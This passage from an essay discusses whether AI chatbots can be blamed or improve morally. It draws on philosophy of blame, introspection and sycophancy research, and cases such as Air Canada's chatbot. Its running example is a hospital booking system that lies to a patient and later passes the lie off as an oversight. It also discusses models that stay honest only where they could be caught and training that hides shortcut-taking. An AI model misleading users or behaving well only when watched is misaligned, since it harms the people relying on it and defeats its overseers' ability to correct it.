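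If the system could accurately tell the patient that it would have mentioned Thursday had she threatened to complain, she would learn a good deal about its reasons. But the researchers chose which feature to ask about, and she might not think to ask about the right one.

Training can also produce accurate reports for the wrong reasons. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models with ordinary training described their internal states accurately, but their descriptions did not change correctly when researchers altered those states. Including such alterations in the training fixed this, but only for the parts of the network that the training covered. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model learned to make good decisions long before it could accurately report how it made them, and the ability to report then appeared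 quite suddenly. A booking system could similarly become good at deciding what to tell patients while its explanations of those decisions remained unreliable.

OpenAI has taken a different approach since December 2025 by training models to confess misconduct. After its main answer, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and the training rewards this report only for honesty. A booking system trained this way might admit that it hadn't checked the cancellations before telling a patient there were no earlier appointments. That would tell her what it did wrong but not why. An admission is still a proper response to criticism, since a clerk can also say "I shouldn't have told you that, and I don't know why I did."

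### People who explain choices they did not make

People also give inaccurate explanations of what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements partly from general beliefs about how people decide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this with the way language models describe themselves. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers asked people to pick a face, then showed them a different one and asked why they had picked it. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

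A system that has reasons for what it does but describes them inaccurately should not escape criticism on that ground. People also give inaccurate explanations for much of what they do, and it is hard to accept that this exempts them from criticism. A man who acts out of envy is no less answerable because he misunderstands his motives, and his mistake may be one more thing to criticise.

But the comparison does not show that machines have reasons. A person who invents a reason for choosing a face has usually acted on many other reasons that day and reported some of them correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also notes that people can be right about what they considered and wrong about how it affected their decision. The clerk may know that he was thinking about lunch but not that the patient's accent also made him less helpful.

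The findings about humans are better grounds for doubting people's explanations than for excusing machines. We can test whether the clerk was really protecting emergency appointments by finding out what he tells patients when no emergency is likely, and the same test would work for the booking system.

An invented reason can also become a real one. If the clerk tells the patient that he holds cancelled appointments for emergencies, she can expect him to treat the next patient the same way, and he may start doing so to avoid looking like a liar. This can only happen if he remembers what he told her.

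### Which entity is answering

When the patient writes "you", she could mean the trained model, which may be serving thousands of other patients at the same moment, or the copy running her conversation. She could also mean the character it presents, which might have a name and a friendly manner, or the company behind it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes it hard to say which agent a person is dealing with, or whether it is the same one as before. A language model keeps no record from one exchange to the next unless somebody supplies it, and several agents can run on one model.

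Suppose the patient learns about the Thursday cancellation after her eleven weeks are up. She opens a new conversation and complains that the system misled her. The hospital has not stored the old conversation, so the copy now running has no record of it. It replies that it is very sorry, that it searched only the main list, and that it should have checked the cancellations too.

This copy has worked out from her complaint what sort of apology she would expect. It might have sent the same one if a clerk had misled her or if she had invented the story. Whether or not the apology is sincere, it doesn't answer her question. The system had known about Thursday, so its explanation falsely presents a lie as an oversight.

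The new copy can still agree that misleading her was wrong, but so could anyone else who heard about it. If it has the same weights and instructions as the earlier copy, it may also be able to say how it tends to treat patients like her, but it cannot say what led to that reply. It should honestly say that it has no record of the conversation and that the system should not have told her this, if it did.

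If the new copy had the same weights and a full transcript, including the hospital's instructions and any written reasoning, it would largely reproduce the internal activity that came before the false reply. It could then explain the reply about as well as the earlier copy could, though the evidence suggests that this may not be very well. So the missing record matters much more than the change of copy. If the developer has since replaced the weights, the new system is more like an outsider reading another system's record.

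The assistant's character doesn't reliably show whom the patient is addressing. If the hospital calls its assistant Holly and later runs Holly on another developer's model, reproaching Holly for the old lie would be like reproaching an actor for something the previous actor in the part did. If the patient wants to criticise the system itself, the best target seems to be the model together with its standing instructions, since these explain its tendency to mislead patients. But it can answer for a particular reply only if someone gives it a record of the conversation. The hospital can keep that record and is still there after the conversation ends, so it is the only one of these that the patient can reliably hold answerable.

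### Who has to stand by what a chatbot says

As Brandom emphasises in his account of reason-giving, an assertion or a promise normally commits the speaker to something. When a chatbot tells the patient that nothing earlier is available, it is not obvious who has made the commitment. The philosopher Philip Nickel and others defend the proxy view, on which a chatbot speaks for the people or companies responsible for it. Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise.

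Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this view for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes them an apology. But Löhr imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner over a year and makes mistakes along the way. It promises to buy a new product as soon as the product goes on sale, but fails to. Amazon did not control or foresee the promise, cannot find out why Alexa broke it, and has not sold a defective device, because the device is still learning. According to Löhr, the owner has a complaint but nobody appropriate to address it to.

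Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap and thinks it leaves two options. People can extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots, or they can deny that chatbots really assert or promise anything, in which case it is unclear how to describe what chatbots do. Löhr prefers the first option.

The gap seems smaller than Löhr suggests. A hospital cannot predict everything a receptionist will tell patients, but if he promises someone an appointment, the hospital can't ignore the promise just because it did not foresee it. It put him at the desk so that patients would rely on what he told them. The same is true of a chatbot on its website. The hospital may not be to blame for a false statement it could not control, but it can still have a duty to correct the statement and make up for the harm. Löhr's Alexa is a harder case because Amazon has warned its customers to expect mistakes,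 but a warning that a device is still learning would not obviously entitle a company to let it make promises.

Löhr is right, though, that the proxy view leaves out why the system acted as it did. The hospital can correct a false statement or honour a promise without being able to tell the patient why the system misled her. If the system acted on a reason, the hospital's reasons for using the system are not a substitute for that reason.

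Holding a chatbot responsible for its promises will not help much unless it can keep them. Suppose a hospital's booking chatbot promises to write to a patient as soon as an appointment becomes free, and the conversation then ends. No later copy of the chatbot can act on the promise unless it is in a record that the copy can read. If the hospital has not set up such a record, and has no staff to write to her instead, it should not let the chatbot make this promise.

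## What moral criticism is for

In the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, the hotel owner Basil Fawlty warns his broken-down car, counts to three, and thrashes it with a branch. In 2006 the biologist Richard Dawkins compared this to blaming criminals. Anyone sensible would look for the fault in the engine, and Dawkins thought that murderers were also machines with a defective part, perhaps because of their genes or upbringing. He wondered why people laugh at Basil but not at a judge who punishes a criminal. He predicted that people would eventually grow out of blame, though he doubted that he would.

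Dawkins makes the comparison because earlier causes determine what both the car and the murderer do. But the scene may instead be funny because the car cannot take a warning, explain itself or resolve to do better, so Basil's outburst achieves nothing that blame normally achieves. If so, whether it is just as silly to reproach a hospital's booking system for misleading a patient depends on what reproaches are for and how the system can respond to them.

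People address moral criticism to its target, but they can blame someone silently or complain about him to a friend. So a good reason to blame a machine may not be a good reason to say anything to it.

### What blame does among people

J. J. C. Smart thought blame was worthwhile when it could change what people do. A teacher has reason to scold a lazy pupil, who may then work harder, but not a pupil who finds the work too difficult. This view explains why Basil's warning is absurd. But if only the effect on conduct matters, it is hard to see what is wrong with blaming an innocent person when that would work just as well.

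Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer also defend blame by its effects, but they focus on its effect on people's ability to respond to reasons. Suppose that after a rebuke the clerk stops lying to patients who look likely to complain. His conduct has improved a little, but he is no better at seeing why patients need the truth. Vargas also assesses the practice of blame as a whole, so a rebuke can be justified even if it changes nobody.

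Miranda Fricker, in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016), holds that the basic form of blame is communicative, and that its point is to bring the moral understanding of the blamer and the wrongdoer closer together. *Minimalist Blame* (Fricker 2025) illustrates this with Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma has made a cruel joke about her old friend Miss Bates in front of a party, and Mr Knightley asks how she could be so unfeeling. Emma blushes but tries to laugh it off, saying that Miss Bates is ridiculous as well as good. Knightley grants this, and says he would let the joke pass if Miss Bates were rich. But she is poor and likely to become poorer, and others will follow Emma's example in how they treat her. By the end Emma is asking herself how she could have been so brutal.

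Knightley concedes a point while criticising Emma, and Fricker thinks a critic should be ready to do so, since people who have been wronged can exaggerate. Emma's remorse is painful, but on Fricker's view it does not harm her, because it consists in seeing what she did for what it was. If so, a critic can tell her what she did without first showing that she deserves to suffer.

Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert see blame as a form of protest. Someone who protests declares that the victim did not deserve such treatment, and wants the wrongdoer or other people to acknowledge this. Talbert thinks protest is largely for the protester and fellow sufferers, so it makes sense even when there is no hope of changing the wrongdoer's mind.

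David Shoemaker and Vargas emphasise what others learn about a person from their blaming someone. When a woman angrily tells a colleague that his racist joke is unacceptable, everyone in the room learns something about her values, and the colleague he was mocking learns that she is an ally. Much blame of this kind happens when the wrongdoer is absent.

T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means revising one's relationship with them because of what their conduct shows about their attitudes. For example, a man who hears that a friend has been mocking him behind his back may stop confiding in that friend.

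Fricker points out that people use the word "blame" for many different things, and that most of these accounts describe something people really do, so they conflict less than they seem to. Blaming a machine might therefore serve some purpose even if it could not achieve everything that blaming a person does.

### When the target is a machine

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine which of these functions blame still serves when its target is an AI system. They argue that if blaming such systems still serves enough of blame's valuable functions, there is a reason to blame them, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. They mean systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them, and for most of the paper they set aside whether these systems are blameworthy.

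They expect moral criticism to lose one of its functions, retribution, when its target is a machine. They don't regret this, because they reject the idea that a guilty party's suffering is good in itself. They also cannot see how blame would harm a machine that feels nothing and probably has no desire to avoid it.

Altehenger and Menges are more hopeful about changing a machine's behaviour. The machine could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if the complaints were justified, or it could learn from them itself. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a machine might even respond better than people do, because it would not suffer from weakness of will or answer blame with counter-accusations. This seems optimistic, because a system can notice a reason and still not act on it, and it may learn to avoid complaints without learning to avoid wrongdoing. If a supervisor makes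 the change, the supervisor is the one responding to the criticism. The patient's "You misled me" then works as a fault report sent to the supervisor through the machine.

Conversation is more difficult. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the AI systems of the time could discuss the wrongness of their actions, because the systems could not explain or justify them. Language models can now discuss their conduct fluently, although their explanations often leave out what influenced it. But Altehenger and Menges argue that blame can start a valuable conversation even if the machine takes no part in it. People still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can no longer explain themselves or ask for forgiveness, and these discussions help the living to recognise moral reasons. People can likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed before the safety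 of pedestrians.

Jefferson observes in *Blaming the dead* that if blame aims to reach wrongdoers or improve them, it is hard to explain why anyone blames the dead. But people blame dead slaveholders for what they did when they could still answer for it, whereas a fixed program could never answer for anything. People can still learn a lot from discussing what a program did without blaming it, as they can with a badly designed road junction.

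Protest and signalling are the purposes of criticism that apply most easily to machines, because bystanders can understand the criticism even if the machine can't. A pedestrian who protests about the self-driving car shows that pedestrians' safety matters. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Someone who objects shows the other customers that she is on their side, and Altehenger and Menges expect such gestures to become more important as machines take over people's work.

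However, she may not have to direct her objection at the robot. Fricker argues that people protest against a deed but blame an agent, and if that is right, she can protest against the order of service without blaming the robot. She could say to the manager, "Your robot is serving the white customers first, and it's a disgrace." The other customers would learn just as much about her. Altehenger and Menges reply that the person really at fault may not be available when a victim needs support. That is true, but she could also tell the other customers that this is outrageous.

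Scanlon's account sets a higher bar for the machine. On his view, a party to a relationship must be able to make decisions and to conform regularly, and not by accident, to the relationship's standards. Altehenger and Menges use the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who takes great pride in his staff plans. If he became careless about them, his employer might give the job to someone else. Now suppose an AI system replaces Stevens, and its users train it to put the staff plan before everything else. It does this for years, then starts to put bargain-hunting first, and its faulty plans lead to quarrels and dismissals. The users stop relying on it, as the employer would have stopped relying on Stevens.

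They add that people have relationships of this kind with organisations and pets. After a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a Munich football stadium in 2021 and injured two spectators, a donor might reasonably have given the group less money for a while. But withdrawing reliance is not always blame, since people also stop relying on a barometer that keeps getting the weather wrong. The butler's replacement differs from the barometer because its priorities have changed for the worse. This function therefore requires the machine to have priorities, though it need not understand the complaint.

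How much blame can do therefore depends on which kind of booking system the patient is dealing with:

| What blame does | Fixed program | Reasons-responsive machine | Rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes conduct | Only if somebody rewrites the rules | Yes, if it can learn from the complaint or keep a record of it | Yes, and because it accepts the complaint |
| Improves the ability to respond to reasons | No | Possibly, through further training | Yes |
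| Brings about shared understanding | Only among people | In part, if it can follow the objection | Yes, and it may correct the critic |
| Protests and signals | To bystanders | To bystanders | To bystanders and to the agent |
| Revises a relationship | Only by ending reliance on a tool | Yes, in response to its priorities | Yes, in response to its commitments |

Criticising a machine can benefit bystanders, but these benefits hardly depend on what the machine is like. People who watch Basil's outburst also learn something from it, mostly about Basil. Benefits to bystanders are therefore weak grounds for choosing the machine as the target.

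### Whether benefits are reasons to blame

Even if blaming the booking system comforted patients, brought them together and made the hospital more careful, that wouldn't show that the system did anything wrong. If blaming it involves thinking that it did, these benefits seem to be the wrong kind of reason to blame it.

Hieronymi (2018) argues in *I'll Bet You Think This Blame Is About You* that I can't resent you because it would do me good, just as I can't become offended to improve my bargaining position. I can stop resenting you because I learn that you trod on my foot by accident. If I learn instead that my resentment is making me miserable, I have a reason to see a therapist, but I have learned nothing about whether you wronged me.

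Hieronymi suggests that the right kind of reason for resentment bears on one of four questions: whether there was a wrong, whether the victim had a claim not to be wronged in that way, whether the wrongdoer is a moral peer, and whether the wrong still threatens the victim's moral standing. The patient clearly had a claim not to be misled. People dispute whether the system is anything like a moral peer, and the comfort she would get from blaming it does not help settle that.

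In Marshall's interview *forgiveness blame reasons*, Hieronymi describes the core of blame as a judgement that someone has shown disrespect or disregard. This judgement is justified if there is good reason to think it true, regardless of its consequences.

The objection also casts doubt on one of the benefits, blame's value as a signal. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is informative because it is often almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. But someone who blamed the robot waiter to display her values would be producing the signal on purpose. If other people knew that this was common, they would learn less from blame. So blame seems to be a good signal only if most people blame because they think somebody did wrong.

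If a machine cannot show disregard, the benefits of saying that it did cannot make the claim true. This holds even if, as a defender might say, the benefits justify the practice of blaming machines rather than each act of blame. In the same way, penalties may be justified because they make a game better, but that does not make a stumble a foul.

Altehenger and Menges do not discuss the objection in these terms, but they do consider whether it is acceptable to blame a machine that is not blameworthy. They accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. But they argue that blaming a person who is not blameworthy is usually unfair because it hurts that person, and that this concern does not apply to a machine if blame cannot hurt it. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it does not answer the charge of falsehood, because an accusation can be false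 without hurting anyone, as when a dead man is accused of a theft he did not commit.

Their broad definition of blame gives them a better reply, because it includes calmly ending a relationship as well as judging and resenting. Ending a relationship is an action, and people can choose an action for its benefits. Hieronymi also distinguishes attitudes from their expression. A mother cannot feel proud of her children in order to build their confidence, but if she is already proud of them, she can say so for that purpose. By the same reasoning, if the patient believes the booking system was dishonest, she can tell it so partly because other patients will benefit from hearing it.

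Whether she should believe the judgement depends on the system. Altehenger, Menges and Peter Schulte have argued that some AI systems show a lack of good will, and if they are right, the judgement can be true. With the fixed program, she can still get most of the same benefits by saying something accurate, such as that the message was false and the hospital should have known it would mislead people.

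### Whether blaming the machine spares its makers

The hospital might be happy for her to blame the machine, since that could spare the people at fault. Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger is real and may sometimes be a reason to blame only the designer or the company. They reply that in some cases no person is to blame, so nobody is spared, and that in others the benefits of responding to the machine immediately may still outweigh the danger.

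In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) describe a 2023 lawsuit in which the families of dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm called nH Predict. The families alleged that the company used the algorithm to refuse care that doctors had approved, knowing that it had a 90% error rate and counting on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and people made every coverage decision.

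Killoran and Park think AI systems cannot be responsible, and that treating them as if they were gives institutions an excuse. They would still use the public's blame as evidence of what went wrong. If patients say they don't know how a system works, it may not be transparent enough. If doctors say they could not change its decision, people may have too little control over it. If the public says no system should ever do such a thing, the system has probably broken a shared moral standard. This is a sensible use of misdirected complaints, but it only helps if somebody then investigates the people behind the system.

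Experiments can test whether people who blame a machine go easier on the humans involved. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that when participants blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether each was a human or a machine.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who assigned a lot of blame to both the developers and the users of harmful AI systems. If a system gave a clearly discriminatory explanation for its decision, such as one based on race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the system more. Across the three studies, how unfair or harmful a decision seemed had little or no effect on how much people blamed the machine. Their blame depended instead on whether they thought machines were suitable things to blame at all, and those who did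 blamed them about as much as they blamed the humans.

Obvious discrimination increased the blame that the makers received, which is reassuring. But the result weakens the case for blaming machines as a form of protest. If people blame a machine about as much for a fair decision as for an unfair one, bystanders can learn little from that blame about what was wrong with the decision. Meier and colleagues, however, found that blame tracked norm violations for machines as well as people, so how closely blame matches what a machine did may depend on the case and on how autonomous the machine seems.

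Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested where blame goes when people can no longer assign it to the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

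Of the 190 participants who passed the attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Across all usable answers, participants gave the AI some of the fault in 97 of 389. Those who thought AI systems had more feelings or a greater ability to plan were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

In the manuscript case, an editor had given an author's confidential work to an AI system. Three participants gave identical answers at first and then changed them in quite different ways:

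| Share of the fault (%) | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One participant's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another's | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The third's | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant who raised the company's share to 55% gave the company all of the AI's share. The one who raised it to 47% kept the three human parties in the same proportions as before. The one who lowered it to 30% more than doubled the author's share.

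Blame on the victim, the user or both rose in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, once the AI could no longer be blamed. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Some increase is natural if people scale up the remaining shares proportionally, so the researchers also counted how often the victim or the user received more than that. This happened in 26 of 95 answers, excluding two that had given the AI all the blame.

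People who blame an AI are not always taking that blame away from its makers. When the option of blaming the AI was removed, the makers often did not receive all the blame that had gone to it. Forbidding people to blame the AI may therefore do less for victims than supporters of a ban expect, because some of the blame may fall on the victims themselves. But the same people answered twice, in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never had the option of blaming the AI, so some people may have changed their answers only because they had second thoughts.

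The format also forced them to lower one party's share of the fault whenever they raised another's, as a court does when it divides compensation. Moral blame does not have to add up to 100%, so a patient could blame a rational booking agent as much as it deserves without blaming the hospital any less.

Even so, how people divide the fault can cost a victim money. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that when a deployer and a user have both been careless, the victim should be able to recover full compensation from either one. This would help if a jury had put most of the blame on a user who couldn't pay, but not if it had shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim.

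### Too little responsibility or too much

Altehenger and Menges said that sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm that an AI system does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to do either. If the machine is not responsible either, nobody is, even though it seems that somebody should be responsible for the harm.

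This argument is more persuasive about particular actions than about the decision to use the machine. A hospital may be unable to predict which patient its booking system will mislead, but it can know that such systems sometimes mislead people, test for this and give patients a telephone number. If it did neither, it is to blame for that, even if it could not have predicted the individual message. There is a real gap in responsibility only if everyone took reasonable care, and then it may be right that nobody is to blame.

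The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks such cases involve too much responsibility rather than too little, and by responsibility he means answerability. In discussing AI agents, he and Baum's group argue that people can be answerable for harm even when they were not at fault. The hospital that chose the booking system, the manager who wrote its instructions, the firm that installed it and the developer that trained the model may all owe the patient an answer. The difficulty is deciding what to do with so many answerable parties.

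If Matthias is asking who deserves blame, this does not fill the gap he described, because someone can owe an explanation without being to blame. But it fits what usually goes wrong for the patient. The hospital tells her to contact the supplier, the supplier says the model came from another company, and that company says it never saw the hospital's instructions. All three replies may be true. A good remedy would be for one party, most naturally the hospital, to answer her first and get whatever it needs from the others. Adding the machine to the parties who owe her an answer would help only if it could tell her something the others could not.

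In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was false, and Air Canada refused to pay. When Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In 2024 it ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

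The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Both of the airline's arguments would have moved responsibility away from the company, one to the chatbot and the other to the customer it misled. Blame moved in the same two directions in the jury experiment.

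California has since barred the first of these arguments by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law does not address whether a machine can be morally responsible. If a hospital's booking system were a rational agent and lied to a patient in California, she could call it a liar and the hospital could agree, but that would not excuse the hospital from paying damages.

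## What moral improvement would require

Damages may compensate a patient, but they don't change what the booking system will tell the next one. People who complain usually want that to change too, and some ways of changing it have little to do with morality. For example, a hospital could record the calls of a clerk who lies to patients. He would probably stop lying on the telephone, but he wouldn't have become more honest, because he would start again if the recorder broke.

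To separate moral improvement from better behaviour, we can ask three things about a change:

1. Does it last once the criticism, and any pressure that came with it, has stopped?
2. Does it extend to new cases, and for the right reason?
3. Could the one who changed defend it, by explaining what was wrong with the old conduct and answering objections to the new?

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a paper on how language models influence people, holds that meaningful persuasion should shift someone's moral inclinations beyond the immediate conversation. The improvement need not be permanent, since a man who tells the truth for five years and then relapses did improve for a while. Lasting change is also not enough, since a lock on the medicine cabinet can stop a thief for decades without improving him morally.

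Suppose the clerk really has stopped telling patients falsehoods about appointments. He then moves to the hospital pharmacy and, to avoid climbing a ladder, tells a customer that her medicine is out of stock. At most, he had learned a rule about appointments. If he had learned the right reason, he should also recognise its limits. If he starts telling patients which other patient cancelled the Thursday appointment and why, he has learned to disclose things rather than to avoid misleading people.

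It is harder to insist that someone who has improved morally must be able to defend the change. Huckleberry Finn has surely improved when he comes to see Jim as a person like himself, even though he thinks that helping Jim escape slavery is wrong and would lose an argument about it. Still, other people can more easily talk someone out of a change they can't defend. A language model's fluent defence proves little by itself, because models often leave what actually influenced them out of their explanations. The defence counts for more when the reason the model gives predicts what it does in cases nobody has discussed with it.

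### Repair, training and persuasion

A programmer could repair the fixed program in an afternoon by making it search the list of cancelled appointments and display "One on Thursday, but we are holding it for emergencies". The repair will last until somebody changes the code, but it covers only that list. If the hospital starts keeping a separate list of cancelled scans, the program will display a message that there are no earlier scans until a programmer repairs it again. The program also cannot defend its new message, because it had no view about the old one, so any moral improvement is in the staff who decided that patients should know.

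A patient can sometimes change what a reasons-responsive machine does just by giving it information. If she tells the machine that she is about to borrow money for a private operation, it may see why she needs the truth and tell her about Thursday. The machine then behaves better, but she has only supplied a fact. Likewise, a clerk does not become more honest by finding out that there is a second list. The machine would have improved morally if it had become better at noticing why patients need the truth when they only hint at the reason.

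Training might achieve that. Suppose the developer trains the machine on thousands of conversations about appointments and rewards it for true replies. Testers then give it 100 requests about appointments and 100 about whether a patient's test results have come back, a topic absent from its training. They also give it 100 requests about test results in which the patient could never find out that a reply was false. The invented figures below illustrate three things the machine might have learned.

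| True replies (of 100) | Appointments | Test results | Test results, patient could never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| Learned a rule about appointments | 95 | 61 | 59 |
| Learned to avoid complaints | 95 | 92 | 60 |
| Learned not to mislead patients | 95 | 93 | 91 |

A hospital that checked only the machine's replies about appointments could not tell whether it had learned not to mislead patients or only to avoid complaints. A machine that had learned only to avoid complaints would also do well on a new subject, and would mislead patients only where nobody could catch it. If the machine has learned not to mislead patients, we can fairly say it has improved, even though nobody persuaded it. That would not show whether it could also justify being honest.

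When the rational agent lied to a patient to end the conversation sooner, it already accepted that it owed patients the truth. She has no new principle to teach it, but she can make it attend to what it set aside. She might say, "I was in pain for eleven weeks because you wanted to be finished with me." Suppose the agent concludes that ending a conversation quickly is no reason to deceive anyone. It then corrects her record and tells the next patient the truth. It applies the same conclusion when the hospital later has it answer questions about the pharmacy's stock. If a manager objects that short conversations let it help more people, it can reply that a truthful answer can also be short, such as "One on Thursday, held for emergencies."

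This would be moral improvement in the full sense, and the agent would have done much of the work itself. But the agent would have to retain its conclusion after the conversation ends, which people normally do and language models normally do not.

### Where the criticism goes

When the patient criticises a language model, it may apologise, check the cancelled appointments and take more care for the rest of the conversation, but her words by themselves don't change what it tells other patients. The effect may even fade within a single long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that the goals of an agent that works for a long time without supervision may shift gradually, even if they were clear at the start.

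The criticism can last longer if somebody writes it down where later copies of the model will read it. The hospital could add "check the cancelled appointments, and say so if we are holding one" to the standing instructions. Some agents can also write notes for themselves. A system that has to read about its own resolution may still have made one. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook, and argued that the notebook works as part of his memory. If Otto notes that he was rude to his neighbour, and is polite to her every day because he has read this, it would be harsh to deny that he has learned from her complaint.

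Otto keeps his notebook in his pocket, but other people may be able to edit a system's notes, and this could change its moral judgements. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight language models about moral dilemmas, then told each model that it had previously given an answer it did not in fact favour. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer 91% of the time, compared with 44% when they attributed the same answer to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Much of the effect came from the word "your" in "your previous answer". Newer models were far more resistant, and GPT-5.4 adopted an answer presented as its own only 12% of the time. But a model may still be unable to tell a forged note from one that records a conclusion it worked hard to reach.

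Retraining changes the model's weights. The hospital might pass the complaint to the developer, who uses it to train the next version. The change then applies in every conversation without a reminder. But training may not preserve the patient's reason for complaining, which was that she had relied on the reply when deciding what to do about her hip. If the developer turns her complaint into a low score for that reply, training makes similar replies less likely without representing what was wrong with them. The model could learn not to mislead patients, or only to avoid the phrase "nothing earlier".

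Criticism within a conversation best preserves a critic's reason but has no effect after the conversation ends. Training has the most lasting effect, but it may omit the reason. To keep it, a note can include the reason for an instruction, and a developer can train a model on explanations as well as scores.

### Giving way to good and bad objections

However the criticism reaches it, the system has to be able to tell good criticism from bad. It has not become more honest if one patient can persuade it to be honest and the next can persuade it to lie.

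Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, and told them that experts, or most people, favoured one. The favoured answer was sometimes the one the benchmark counted as correct and sometimes the other. They also tried asking the models to reason first, and telling them to judge independently of what others thought.

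| | Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure (%) | Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2 | 31.8 |
| Moral questions | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Moral questions, reasoning first | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| Moral questions, told to judge independently | 17.2 | 16.3 |

On factual questions, the models gave way to pressure more often when doing so improved their answers. On moral questions, they gave way almost equally often whether it made their answers better or worse. Reasoning first made the models give way more often, and an instruction to judge independently made them give way less often, but neither made them better at distinguishing helpful pressure from misleading pressure. Kim and Flanigan also examined 250 moral cases in which a model had reasoned and then given way to misleading pressure. In about 82% of them, the pressure had distorted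 the reasoning. On factual questions, the models more often reached the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

These results may be weaker evidence about criticism than they seem. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about the rate expected from guessing. If they could not tell which answer was right to begin with, they were unlikely to be able to tell which pressure was helpful. Most of the models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3. The pressure also included no reasons. "Experts disagree with you" may be evidence of a mistake, but unlike "I relied on what you told me", it does not identify the mistake.

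Wang and Koch had models answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. The models moved 30–50% of the way towards that position when it was at most two points from their own, but only 7–24% of the way when it was four or more points away. Differences in how persuasive another model rated the arguments explained little of this gap. In 157 trials with distant positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved to the position the argument recommended.

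Models therefore do not simply give in to any argument. But how far an argument asks someone to move is a poor guide to whether it is a good one. Someone who defended slavery needed to change their views a great deal, and a mind that resisted larger changes more firmly would have resisted the best arguments against slavery most. The same models were also swayed by being outnumbered. When Wang and Koch had three other copies of a model argue against its answer, the more capable models gave way in 41.5% of trials and the less capable ones in 91.5%, although three copies of one model are hardly independent.

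One part of the study comes closer to self-correction. After a model had adopted a planted answer, Wang and Koch gave it an argument for the answer it had originally preferred. Seven of the eight models kept the planted answer in 26–47% of cases, and the eighth, a small older model, kept it in 86%. Most of the models therefore usually gave up the planted answer, but only after being given an argument for the original one. Returning to an earlier opinion is an improvement only if that opinion was better.

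A hospital could learn more by testing how its booking agent responds to good and bad reasons. Testers could tell some copies of the agent that patients rely on its replies when they make plans, which is a good reason to be honest. They could tell other copies, just as insistently, that white lies keep patients calm, which is a bad reason to deceive someone about an appointment. They could then check which argument changed the agent's replies, and whether the change carried over to the pharmacy's customers. An agent that changed only in response to the good argument would show the discernment that Kim and Flanigan did not find.

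### Training that hides the fault

A developer who penalises misconduct may end up with a model that only looks better. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is taking shortcuts, such as getting software to pass a test without making it work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was not used for any released model.

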